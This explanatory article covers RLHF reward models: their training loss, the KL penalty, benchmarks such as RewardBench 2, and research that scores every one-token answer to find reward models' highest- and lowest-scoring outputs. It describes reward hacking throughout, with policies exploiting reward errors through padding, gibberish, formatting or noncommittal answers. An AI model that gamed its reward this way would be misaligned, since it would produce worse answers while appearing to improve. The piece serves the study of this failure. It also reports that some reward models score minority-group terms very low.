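# The Highest- and Lowest-Scoring Answers of a Reward Model, and What They Say About Reward Hacking

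## Reward models and how policies are trained on them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on human judgments to give higher scores to answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model.

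If a program can check an answer, by running code against tests or comparing a result with the known solution, it can supply the reward in place of a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can, partly because a learned reward model is an approximation, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors during training. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so developers still use learned reward models for it.

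Researchers can examine a reward model on ordinary answers, which people or language models write without trying to raise the score. They can also search for the highest- and lowest-scoring of all possible answers. The reason to search is that training pushes a language model toward high scores, so the reward model's harmful errors may well be in answers that score near the top, though it is less clear whether they are in those with the very highest scores.

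### Tokens and the number of possible answers

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. Meta's Llama 3 models have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 models about 256,000. Many of these tokens look nothing like an answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) lists word fragments from many languages, scraps of code, emoji, variants of whitespace and control tokens.

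A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. It produces an answer by repeatedly sampling a token from these probabilities and appending it to the text. The probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers. Researchers call a model in this role a policy. The base policy is the policy before any optimization against the reward model.

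The number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000 answers of one token, about 16 billion of two and about 10¹⁰² of twenty. A computer can score every one-token answer, but scoring every twenty-token answer will never be feasible.

### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers, typically both sampled from a language model, and marks the better one. These marks are not ground truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may favor a confident answer even when it is wrong.

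To get from pairs to scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength *p* and sets the chance that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* at *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, the chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, with *r* as the reward model's score,

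$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs in the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big).$$

If both answers have the same score, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Pairs in the wrong order therefore change the network's weights the most, and pairs that already have a wide gap in the right direction barely change them.

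A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. Its training therefore starts from weights the language model already learned from large amounts of text.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it stays the same if we add 100 to every score, or a different constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy under the training objective described below. A score of 4 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. It does not mean that an answer is better than one that scores 2 on another prompt, and it cannot be compared with a 4 from another reward model. To compare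 models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each model's scores so that the base policy's average is zero.

Scores for the same prompt can be compared, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change how the answers rank. It therefore makes sense to ask which answer scores highest and which scores lowest. But the loss constrains the scores only through the answers in the training data, and the score of any other answer depends on how the network generalizes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attribute reward models' systematic failures to limited annotated examples that don't cover the range of answers a policy can produce. Answers unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution, and they include nearly all of the 10¹⁰² strings of twenty tokens.

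### The training objective

Once the reward model is fixed, developers adjust the policy π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. Take prompts from a training set, let the policy answer them, score the answers and average. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base policy π₀. Its core is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which for a given prompt is the average, over the policy's own answers, of

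$$\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x).$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is zero when the two are identical, and it grows when the trained policy often gives answers that the base policy would rarely give. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives once in a thousand tries, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

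The penalty subtracts β points of reward for each nat of divergence between the policy and its starting point. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 6.9 nats subtracts 0.69 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than that. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its start. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty.

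*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) expresses the same trade-off as a constrained problem, maximizing the expected score while keeping the KL divergence below a limit *K*. This limit measures optimization pressure, or how hard the procedure pushes the policy toward high scores. Best-of-n sampling applies such pressure without training, by drawing *n* answers from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest score. For *n* = 1,000, this amounts to a KL divergence of about 6 nats.

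The score in this objective stands in for the true quality of an answer. Researchers call the score the proxy reward and the true quality the gold reward. Nobody observes the gold reward directly, so experiments often use a larger reward model in its place. This lets researchers measure the gap between the two rewards without paying for new human judgments at every step.

### Optimum and pessimum

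For a given prompt, the optimum is the highest-scoring answer among all those allowed, and the pessimum is the lowest-scoring. (The adjectives are optimal and pessimal.) Both depend on which answers are allowed, so a claim about a reward model's "highest-scoring answer" is incomplete unless it specifies that set. The best single token may be a pleasant noun, while the best string of exactly twenty tokens may be something no person would write. The best fluent text will be different again, and the best string of any kind up to some maximum length may be a mixture of words, code and punctuation. Adding answers to the set can never lower the top score or raise the bottom one.

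A researcher who scores every allowed answer will find the highest-scoring one. With longer answers, scoring every one is impossible, so a search returns only the best answer it found. The true optimum scores at least as high and may look quite different.

### Three questions about one score

People easily confuse three questions: how the score behaves on ordinary answers, what its extremes are, and which answers a trained policy reaches. A small example helps to separate them. Suppose the prompt is "My bread came out dense. What went wrong?" and a base policy gives only the four answers below. All the numbers are made up, and both rewards are on the same scale.

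| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Share of the base policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: "It probably needed longer to rise. Wait until the dough has doubled in size." | 2.0 | 2.0 | about 7 in 10 |
| Padded: "Great question! So many things affect bread, and every baker's path is different. Rising time may be one factor." | 2.6 | 0.5 | about 1 in 10 |
| Rude: "You rushed it, obviously. Learn to read a recipe." | −1.5 | −1.0 | about 2 in 10 |
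| Gibberish: twenty tokens beginning "loaf }} warmly ;; yes rise **" | 5.0 | −6.0 | about 1 in 10¹⁰² |

This reward model seems to work reasonably well on ordinary answers. Of the three possible pairs among the good, padded and rude answers, it orders two correctly and fails only on the good answer against the padded one. No test built from the base policy's answers would include the gibberish.

Among all four answers, the optimum (the highest-scoring answer) is the gibberish, which is the worst answer by the gold reward. The pessimum (the lowest-scoring answer) is the rude one, even though it names the likely cause. If only fluent text counts, the optimum is the padded answer and the pessimum is still the rude one.

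The penalty also affects which answers a trained policy gives. At β = 0.1, a policy that always gave the gibberish would earn 5.0 points but lose 23.5 for moving 235 nats from the base policy. Always giving the padded answer would earn 2.6 and lose 0.23, for a net score of 2.37. That is higher than the net score for always giving the good answer (1.96) or staying with the base policy (1.36). Training therefore favors the padded answer, although the reward model scores the gibberish nearly twice as high.

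With a much weaker penalty, β = 0.01, the gibberish scores slightly higher after the penalty, at 2.65 against 2.58. Even then, a training run might never find it, because the policy learns from answers it has sampled. It would have to sample that string by chance, or sample a chain of intermediate answers with rising scores that leads there.

The move from the base policy to the padded answer is a case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of giving better answers. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also applies the term to programs that game their tests and to agents that tamper with the environment they run in, but only the exploitation of a learned reward concerns reward models. Overoptimization is the regime in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in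 which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of answer quality.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more strictly, relative to the base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The two rewards may differ by any amount on behavior the base policy rarely or never produces. The bread example meets both conditions. The proxy and the gold reward correlate at 0.88 over the base policy's answers, which most developers would be happy with. Yet a policy that always gives the padded answer has a gold reward of 0.5, compared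 with the base policy's average of 1.25. This drop occurs without the policy ever producing the optimum.

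## What tests on ordinary answers measure and miss

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy. They collect prompts with answers that people or checking programs have labeled as better or worse, score every answer with the model, and count how often the better one scores higher. On pairs of answers, random guessing gets 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of this test. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people typed into a chatbot. The answers come from 20 language models and from human writers. The table lists its six domains, with the scores of the best reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

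| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements, often subtle ones | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | They reach the wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where the model should refuse | 96.7 |
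| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right | 81.2 |

The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gaps among the right ones. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, and the Skywork model's is 84.1. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench of 2024, which used pairs of answers. Several leading models get only about 40% on precise instruction following.

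A language model inserted some of the false statements because it was instructed to. But none of these answers were written to get a high score, so they still count as ordinary answers.

### From accuracy to the trained policy

A developer who consults a benchmark wants to know which reward model will produce the best policy. Malik and colleagues first tested whether benchmark scores predict this for best-of-n. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests of math, coding, knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers.

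The paper reports training the same policy with 17 reward models, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy started at an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought it to about 60, so within that range benchmark scores were little help in choosing between them. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse and often failed to improve the policy at all. These had started from a different model than the policy did. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, for example, worked poorly for training the Tulu policy, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Performance also dropped when a reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts in the PPO run. The paper therefore advises developers to apply the recipe of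 a top-ranked reward model to their own model rather than simply download that reward model.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) had already found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of optimizing against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible gain in gold reward a policy achieved by optimizing the proxy. The rank correlation between this measure and accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Those correlations are not small, but the paper calls the relationship weak, partly because policies optimized against equally accurate reward models could produce very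 different results. The reward models in this experiment also differed only in label noise, while those from different developers differ in many more ways.

Accuracy predicts policy improvement less well with such models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained each of four small policies with each of 13 public reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy. A reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

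*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment before choosing between two answers. The two scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. But a policy trained with one of them kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed, even though the reward rose steadily in both runs.

Lai and colleagues then had another language model check the written judgments against reference judgments. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct choices by the reward model behind the collapse rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other reward model. In the paper's example, a reward model picks a sympathetic answer over a cold one because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. A test on pairs counts that choice as correct, but a policy trained with that reward model can learn to add bullet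 points and leave out the sympathy. The unsound reasons are a plausible cause of the collapse, though it's hard to be sure from a comparison of only two reward models.

Wen and colleagues also looked at which test pairs predict best, and found that these were pairs of a middling and a poor answer for best-of-n, and pairs of a very good and a middling answer for PPO. They attribute the difference to PPO pushing the policy harder, so that more of its answers come from the top of the range and errors there matter more.

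### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. The usual algorithms, called policy gradient methods, sample several answers and make those with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If all the sampled answers have nearly the same score, the model being trained barely changes.

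Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers *y* and *y*′ drawn independently from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

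Suppose a policy always gives one of four decent answers. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, in the right order, and gives −1 to rude answers that the policy never produces. Another scores the same four answers from −0.5 to 1 but puts two adjacent answers in the wrong order. The policy will learn very little from the first reward model, even though it is perfectly accurate, and will move quickly toward the better answers with the second.

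Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast, provided it scores one good answer far above all others. The second proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

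Their experiments with ordinary language models support the same conclusion. They trained five reward models on different mixes of data and made a sixth by squeezing the gold reward's scores together without changing their order. The sixth therefore ordered every pair of the policy's own answers correctly, while the other five ordered 59% to 66% of pairs correctly. But the sixth model's variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others after rescaling, and training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

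That advantage doesn't last through longer training, because the gold reward levels off sooner under a learned reward model and reward hacking may make it start to fall. Razin and colleagues note that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to this. They also show that in best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This helps explain why accuracy predicts results better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning.

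Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. This dependence may partly explain why lineage mattered so much in the PPO runs of RewardBench 2.

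### Why a sample cannot bound a maximum

Accuracy and reward variance are both averages over sampled answers. Optimization searches for high-scoring answers, however rare, and a sample gives much less information about those.

Suppose a developer draws 2,000 answers from a policy, about as many as RewardBench 2 has prompts, and finds no failures, meaning bad answers that score above all the good ones. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0015, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.15%.

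For a policy that gives one answer at a time, that may be good enough. Best-of-1000 draws a thousand answers, however, and at a failure rate of 0.15% the chance that at least one of them is a failure is

$$1-(1-0.0015)^{1000} \approx 0.78.$$

Since a failure outscores every good answer, best-of-1000 returns a failure whenever its 1000 answers include one. It could therefore still go wrong on 78% of its attempts, even though the test found no failures. To bring this figure down to 1% with the same confidence, the developer would need to test about 300,000 answers and find no failures.

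Tests on sampled answers are even less able to measure the maximum score. If the policy gives an answer once in a billion tries, a sample of 2,000 has about a two-in-a-million chance of containing it, so its score has almost no effect on test results. Yet that score could be the highest of all, by any margin. A sample can't put an upper limit on the maximum without some assumption about how scores vary between answers. So a reward model can rank near the top of a leaderboard and still give gibberish a very high score.

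### Small average error and large regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) makes the general point that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning one that earns much less gold reward than a good policy would. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves a result of this kind for best-of-n and states the conditions.

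They consider a single prompt and assume that both rewards lie between zero and some fixed maximum. The error ε is the root of the average squared difference between the proxy and the gold reward, taken over the base policy's answers. For any ε up to ¼, they construct a base policy, a reward model and a gold reward for which the regret of best-of-n is at least roughly

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The regret is this large even though the base policy gives good answers reasonably often, so the cause is not a shortage of good candidates.

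A reward model with a given average error can be slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong in a few places. Against best-of-n, the worst arrangement puts all the error on about one answer in *n*, which is rare enough for the error on each to be large but common enough that a sample of *n* will probably include one. Suppose ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model could be off by 0.1 on one answer in 100, or by a full point on one answer in 10,000, and the average squared error would be 0.0001 either way. Best-of-100 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one misscored answer in the first case, and best-of-10,000 has the same chance in the second. The possible damage therefore grows with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times more sampling allows ten times more damage with no change in the average error.

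The theorem is about the worst case, and many reward models will do better. Huang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the regret, with a similar term that grows with √*n* and another that shrinks with *n*, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. A moderate *n* is therefore best. In one of their experiments, on grade-school math problems, the share of correct answers rose with *n* and then fell. A developer usually can't tell in advance at what *n* the decline will start.

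Rare errors seem less dangerous in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy and the gold reward differ only on answers that are unlikely enough at the start, training on either one gives nearly the same policy, because each answer's influence on the policy gradient is proportional to its current probability. Best-of-n can find a rare error by drawing enough samples, whereas policy gradient has to raise the error's probability from a tiny initial value. But the initial probability required for the guarantee to hold shrinks exponentially with training time. The proof also assumes a simple type of policy, a single prompt and exact gradients.

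By the same analysis, some errors on common answers are harmless too. If a bad answer scores above a good one but below the policy's average, training generally won't make the bad answer more likely. Shang and colleagues built a version of accuracy that doesn't count such errors. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

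### Controlled edits of ordinary answers

Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not which features of an answer affect its score. Comparing the average scores of, say, long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long answers may differ in other ways, such as being more helpful. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to rewrite each answer to change only one attribute.

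Language models also correct unrelated errors when they rewrite text, which can distort the comparison. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with movie reviews, adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should have no effect on the score. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

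The solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring its original attribute. The second rewrite of the review began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because rewriting removed the typos from both. Over many reviews, this double rewrite kept giving an effect near zero as typos became more frequent, while the estimates from simpler methods moved further from it. The method provably works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute.

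The method estimated much smaller effects of length in leading reward models than the simple averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias toward long answers may be largely an artifact of how people measured it. They also say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects a policy trained on its scores. A small effect per answer could still matter if length is the easiest thing for the policy to change.

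Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, edit answers to find out what reverses a reward model's preference. They start with a pair of answers and have GPT-4o make the higher-scoring one worse, or the lower-scoring one better, on one of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity or correctness. GPT-4o first picks out the words relevant to the attribute and then focuses its edits on them, which keeps the new answer close to the original. The share of pairs whose order flips shows how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute.

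One of the study's three small reward models was trained on harmlessness data. On such prompts, its preferences flipped most often when an edit made the better answer more harmful or less evasive, which suggests that the method detects real differences. The method also revealed faults. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, the better answer avoided the question, and its score rose when GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user. Jiang and colleagues found that two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters each, also favored some disrespectful edits.

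Both methods test more than a fixed benchmark does, because they create answers that weren't in the data. But the edited answers have to read as normal text and stay close to an existing answer for the comparison to be meaningful, so these methods can show that rudeness raises a score but won't find a string of code fragments and punctuation that raises it much more.

### How often a fault occurs

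Tests on ordinary answers can estimate how often a fault occurs. If 100 of 2,000 answers sampled from a policy show a certain fault, its rate is about 5%, give or take one percentage point. A search for extremes that finds a terrible answer with a high score proves that such an answer exists, but not how often the policy would give it, if ever.

The estimate holds only for the policy and prompts that the sample came from, so the developer has to sample again once training changes the policy. RewardBench 2 doesn't measure everyday error rates, because its makers chose difficult prompts and wrong answers. A reward model's score of 66% on precise instruction following doesn't mean that it gets a third of such comparisons wrong in everyday use.

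Even so, frequency matters a great deal for reward hacking. In the bread example, the base policy gave the padded answer about one time in ten, so a sample of 2,000 answers would contain around 200 copies of it. A developer who compared the scores of those copies with human judgments would see that the reward model overrates padding, which training at β = 0.1 then favors. A search for the highest score would return the gibberish instead.

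## Scoring every possible one-token answer

One way to find a reward model's highest and lowest scores is to score every possible one-token answer. Christian and colleagues did this with ten public reward models and called the method exhaustive token search. They took some inspiration from the programmer Bruce Dawson, who argued for testing math functions on every possible floating-point number, since there are only four billion.

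### How the search works

The prompt has to invite a one-word answer, because otherwise every candidate would be a bad one. Christian and colleagues chose "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to this prompt. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranking of about 128,000 candidates for reward models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. They later repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

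Nine of the ten reward models were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025 and have between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The tenth was the leading 2-billion-parameter model. Four started from Gemma 2 and six from versions of Llama 3. Scoring each one-token answer takes one run of the network, so scoring every answer to a single prompt takes about 1.8 million runs across the ten models.

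Scoring every possible answer is practical for one-token answers but not for longer ones. A computer that scored a thousand answers per second would get through the 128,000 one-token answers in about two minutes. It would need six months for the 16 billion two-token answers and 66,000 years for the 2 quadrillion three-token answers.

A preference-trained language model could rank the tokens with less computation, because a single run gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary coming next. When Christian and colleagues tried this, words like "The" and "A" ranked near the top, since many sentences begin with them. A reward model scores "The" as a complete answer, and it is a poor one. The researchers add that a different prompt might have made the two kinds of ranking more alike.

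### The highest-scoring tokens

Two of the ten models make a good comparison because they come from the same developer. GRM-Gemma2-2B started from Gemma 2 and GRM-Llama3.2-3B from Llama 3.2. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, reports that the developer used the same preference data for both. The table lists the eight highest-scoring words for each model. Vocabularies have separate tokens for "love", "Love" and "LOVE", and for the same word with and without a leading space, so the table gives only the highest-scoring version of each word.

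| Place | GRM-Gemma2-2B | Score | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LOVE | 4.59 | freedom | 3.36 |
| 2 | felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| 3 | sonder | 4.22 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| 4 | Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
| 5 | HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |
| 6 | bliss | 3.92 | Opportunity | 2.64 |
| 7 | JOY | 3.92 | UNITY | 2.44 |
| 8 | miraculous | 3.88 | loyalty | 2.36 |

Each model scores answers on its own scale, so only the rankings can be compared. Christian and colleagues see a more individualistic and active idea of value in the Llama list, and a more emotional and interdependent one in the Gemma list. The difference is one of degree, since the Llama list also includes "UNITY" and "loyalty". Some form of "love" ranked first in eight of the ten models. The top answer was "freedom" in the Llama model discussed here and "LIFE" in another Llama model, from the developer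 Skywork.

"Sonder" is the oddest word in the table. The writer John Koenig coined it in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid and complex as one's own. It isn't a bad answer, but very few people would give it, and a benchmark would be unlikely to include it. The score may not reflect Koenig's meaning, because "sonder" is also a common German prefix meaning "special".

The results were stranger for a third model from the same developer, GRM-Llama3-8B. "LOVE" scored highest, but second place went to a control token that marks the end of a text, which on its own amounts to an empty answer. "Subjective" came third, and the top twenty included bits of code such as ".Nullable" and "InterruptedException". This model was seventeenth on the RewardBench leaderboard.

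The scores had a positive skew in all ten models, meaning that most tokens scored fairly low and a few scored far above the rest. Skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, ranged from 0.07 to 1.76. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, the average score was −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. "LOVE" was about seven standard deviations above the average, while the lowest-scoring token was only about three below it.

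Christian and colleagues suggest that this shape may suit reinforcement learning, which pushes a policy toward high scores and so depends most on differences among good answers. But any sensible scoring of these candidates would produce some skew, because only a small fraction of the vocabulary could answer the question at all, and the other tokens, such as a semicolon or half a Turkish word, are about equally wrong.

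Christian and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of all token pairs that two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was positive for every pair of models, but the rankings still differed considerably.

Models close together on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to have similar token rankings. In a regression, leaderboard position and base model together explained 80% of the variation in similarity, and leaderboard position was by far the stronger factor. This may mean that a model's performance on a benchmark of ordinary answers is related to how it scores very unusual ones. But the two factors are hard to separate with ten models, because the three large Gemma models ranked second, third and fifth and all six Llama models ranked between tenth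 and twentieth.

Common words also tend to score higher. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with how often each word appears in a large collection of British English. They found a significant positive relationship in all ten models for the "best" prompt, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, which could explain the result for the two positive prompts, so the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for each word's sentiment. The relationship was then significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

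They liken this to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things because they have seen them often. They suspect that how common a word is in the language model's pretraining data affects its reward score. The evidence is good for the "worst" prompt but rather weak for "best". The effect is also too weak to keep the uncommon words "felicity" and "sonder" out of the top three.

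### The lowest-scoring tokens

GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B differ even more at the bottom of their rankings. In the Gemma model, the lowest-scoring tokens are mostly words for rape, murder and massacre, along with Hitler, Nazis, profanity and slurs. In the Llama model, they are mostly fragments of code, such as ".startswith" and long rows of number signs. Its lowest-scoring token is ".assertFalse", at −11.4.

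Christian and colleagues see signs that harmlessness training strongly influenced the Gemma list and helpfulness training the Llama list. Developers often collect separate comparisons for these two aims. Annotators choose the less harmful answer in one set and the more useful answer in the other. But the follow-up reports that the developer used the same preference data for both models. If so, the data can't explain why their lowest-scoring tokens are so different, and the pretrained models that the two reward models started from are a more likely source.

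Both lists also contain terms for minority groups. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" has the second-lowest score, and the only token below it is a code fragment. In the Gemma model, "blacks" is among the 25 lowest-scoring of about 256,000 tokens, close to words for killers and massacres.

Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is in the training data. Suppose many harmlessness comparisons begin with a hostile question about some group. The rejected answer joins in the hostility and names the group several times, while the preferred answer declines and doesn't name it. The network can lower its loss by using any feature that is more common in rejected answers, including the group's name. The reward model could then give a low score to any answer containing the name, even when the question is about the greatest thing ever. Some hate-speech detectors similarly flag harmless sentences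 with words such as "Muslim" or "mosque", because those words appeared mostly in hateful contexts in their training examples.

This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by counting how often each term appears in preferred and in rejected answers, or by training two reward models that differ only in whether their data include harmlessness comparisons. Christian and colleagues did neither, and they point out that poor documentation of training data makes it hard to trace a behavior to a particular choice by the developer.

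Many of the other models' lowest-scoring tokens name sensitive subjects rather than bad things, which gives the explanation some indirect support. Skywork's Llama model gave very low scores to "Syria", "Venezuela" and "Crimea", and a model from the developer RLHFlow gave them to both "Democrats" and "Republicans". A reward model that had learned to avoid sensitive subjects might well score them this way. That would not explain why "airlines", "semesters" and "glanced" are near the bottom in the model that was second on the leaderboard.

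### Why "best" and "worst" are not opposites

Scores for the "best" prompt were very close to those for "greatest". The "worst" prompt reversed the ranking only for some tokens. "Happiness" is a good answer to the "best" prompt and a poor one to "worst", and "cancer" is the reverse, but ".assertFalse" is a bad answer to both.

Christian and colleagues separated the two patterns by adding each token's scores on the two prompts and, separately, subtracting one score from the other. The constant that the loss leaves free for each prompt doesn't affect the order of the tokens, because it shifts all the sums equally and all the differences equally.

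Ranking the tokens by "best" score minus "worst" score gives lists that most people would agree with. In many of the models, "joy", "love", "peace" and "kindness" are at the top, and "war", "death", "cruelty" and "cancer" are at the bottom. GRM-Llama3-8B ranks "pizza" first, with "bacon", "tacos" and "kittens" also near the top.

The sum shows which tokens score high or low regardless of the question. Noncommittal answers such as "subjective", "Depends", "disputed" and "Impossible" have the highest sums. They are reasonable replies to a question about the best or worst thing ever, which has no correct answer. A policy trained on these scores could also use them to score well without working out what the question was.

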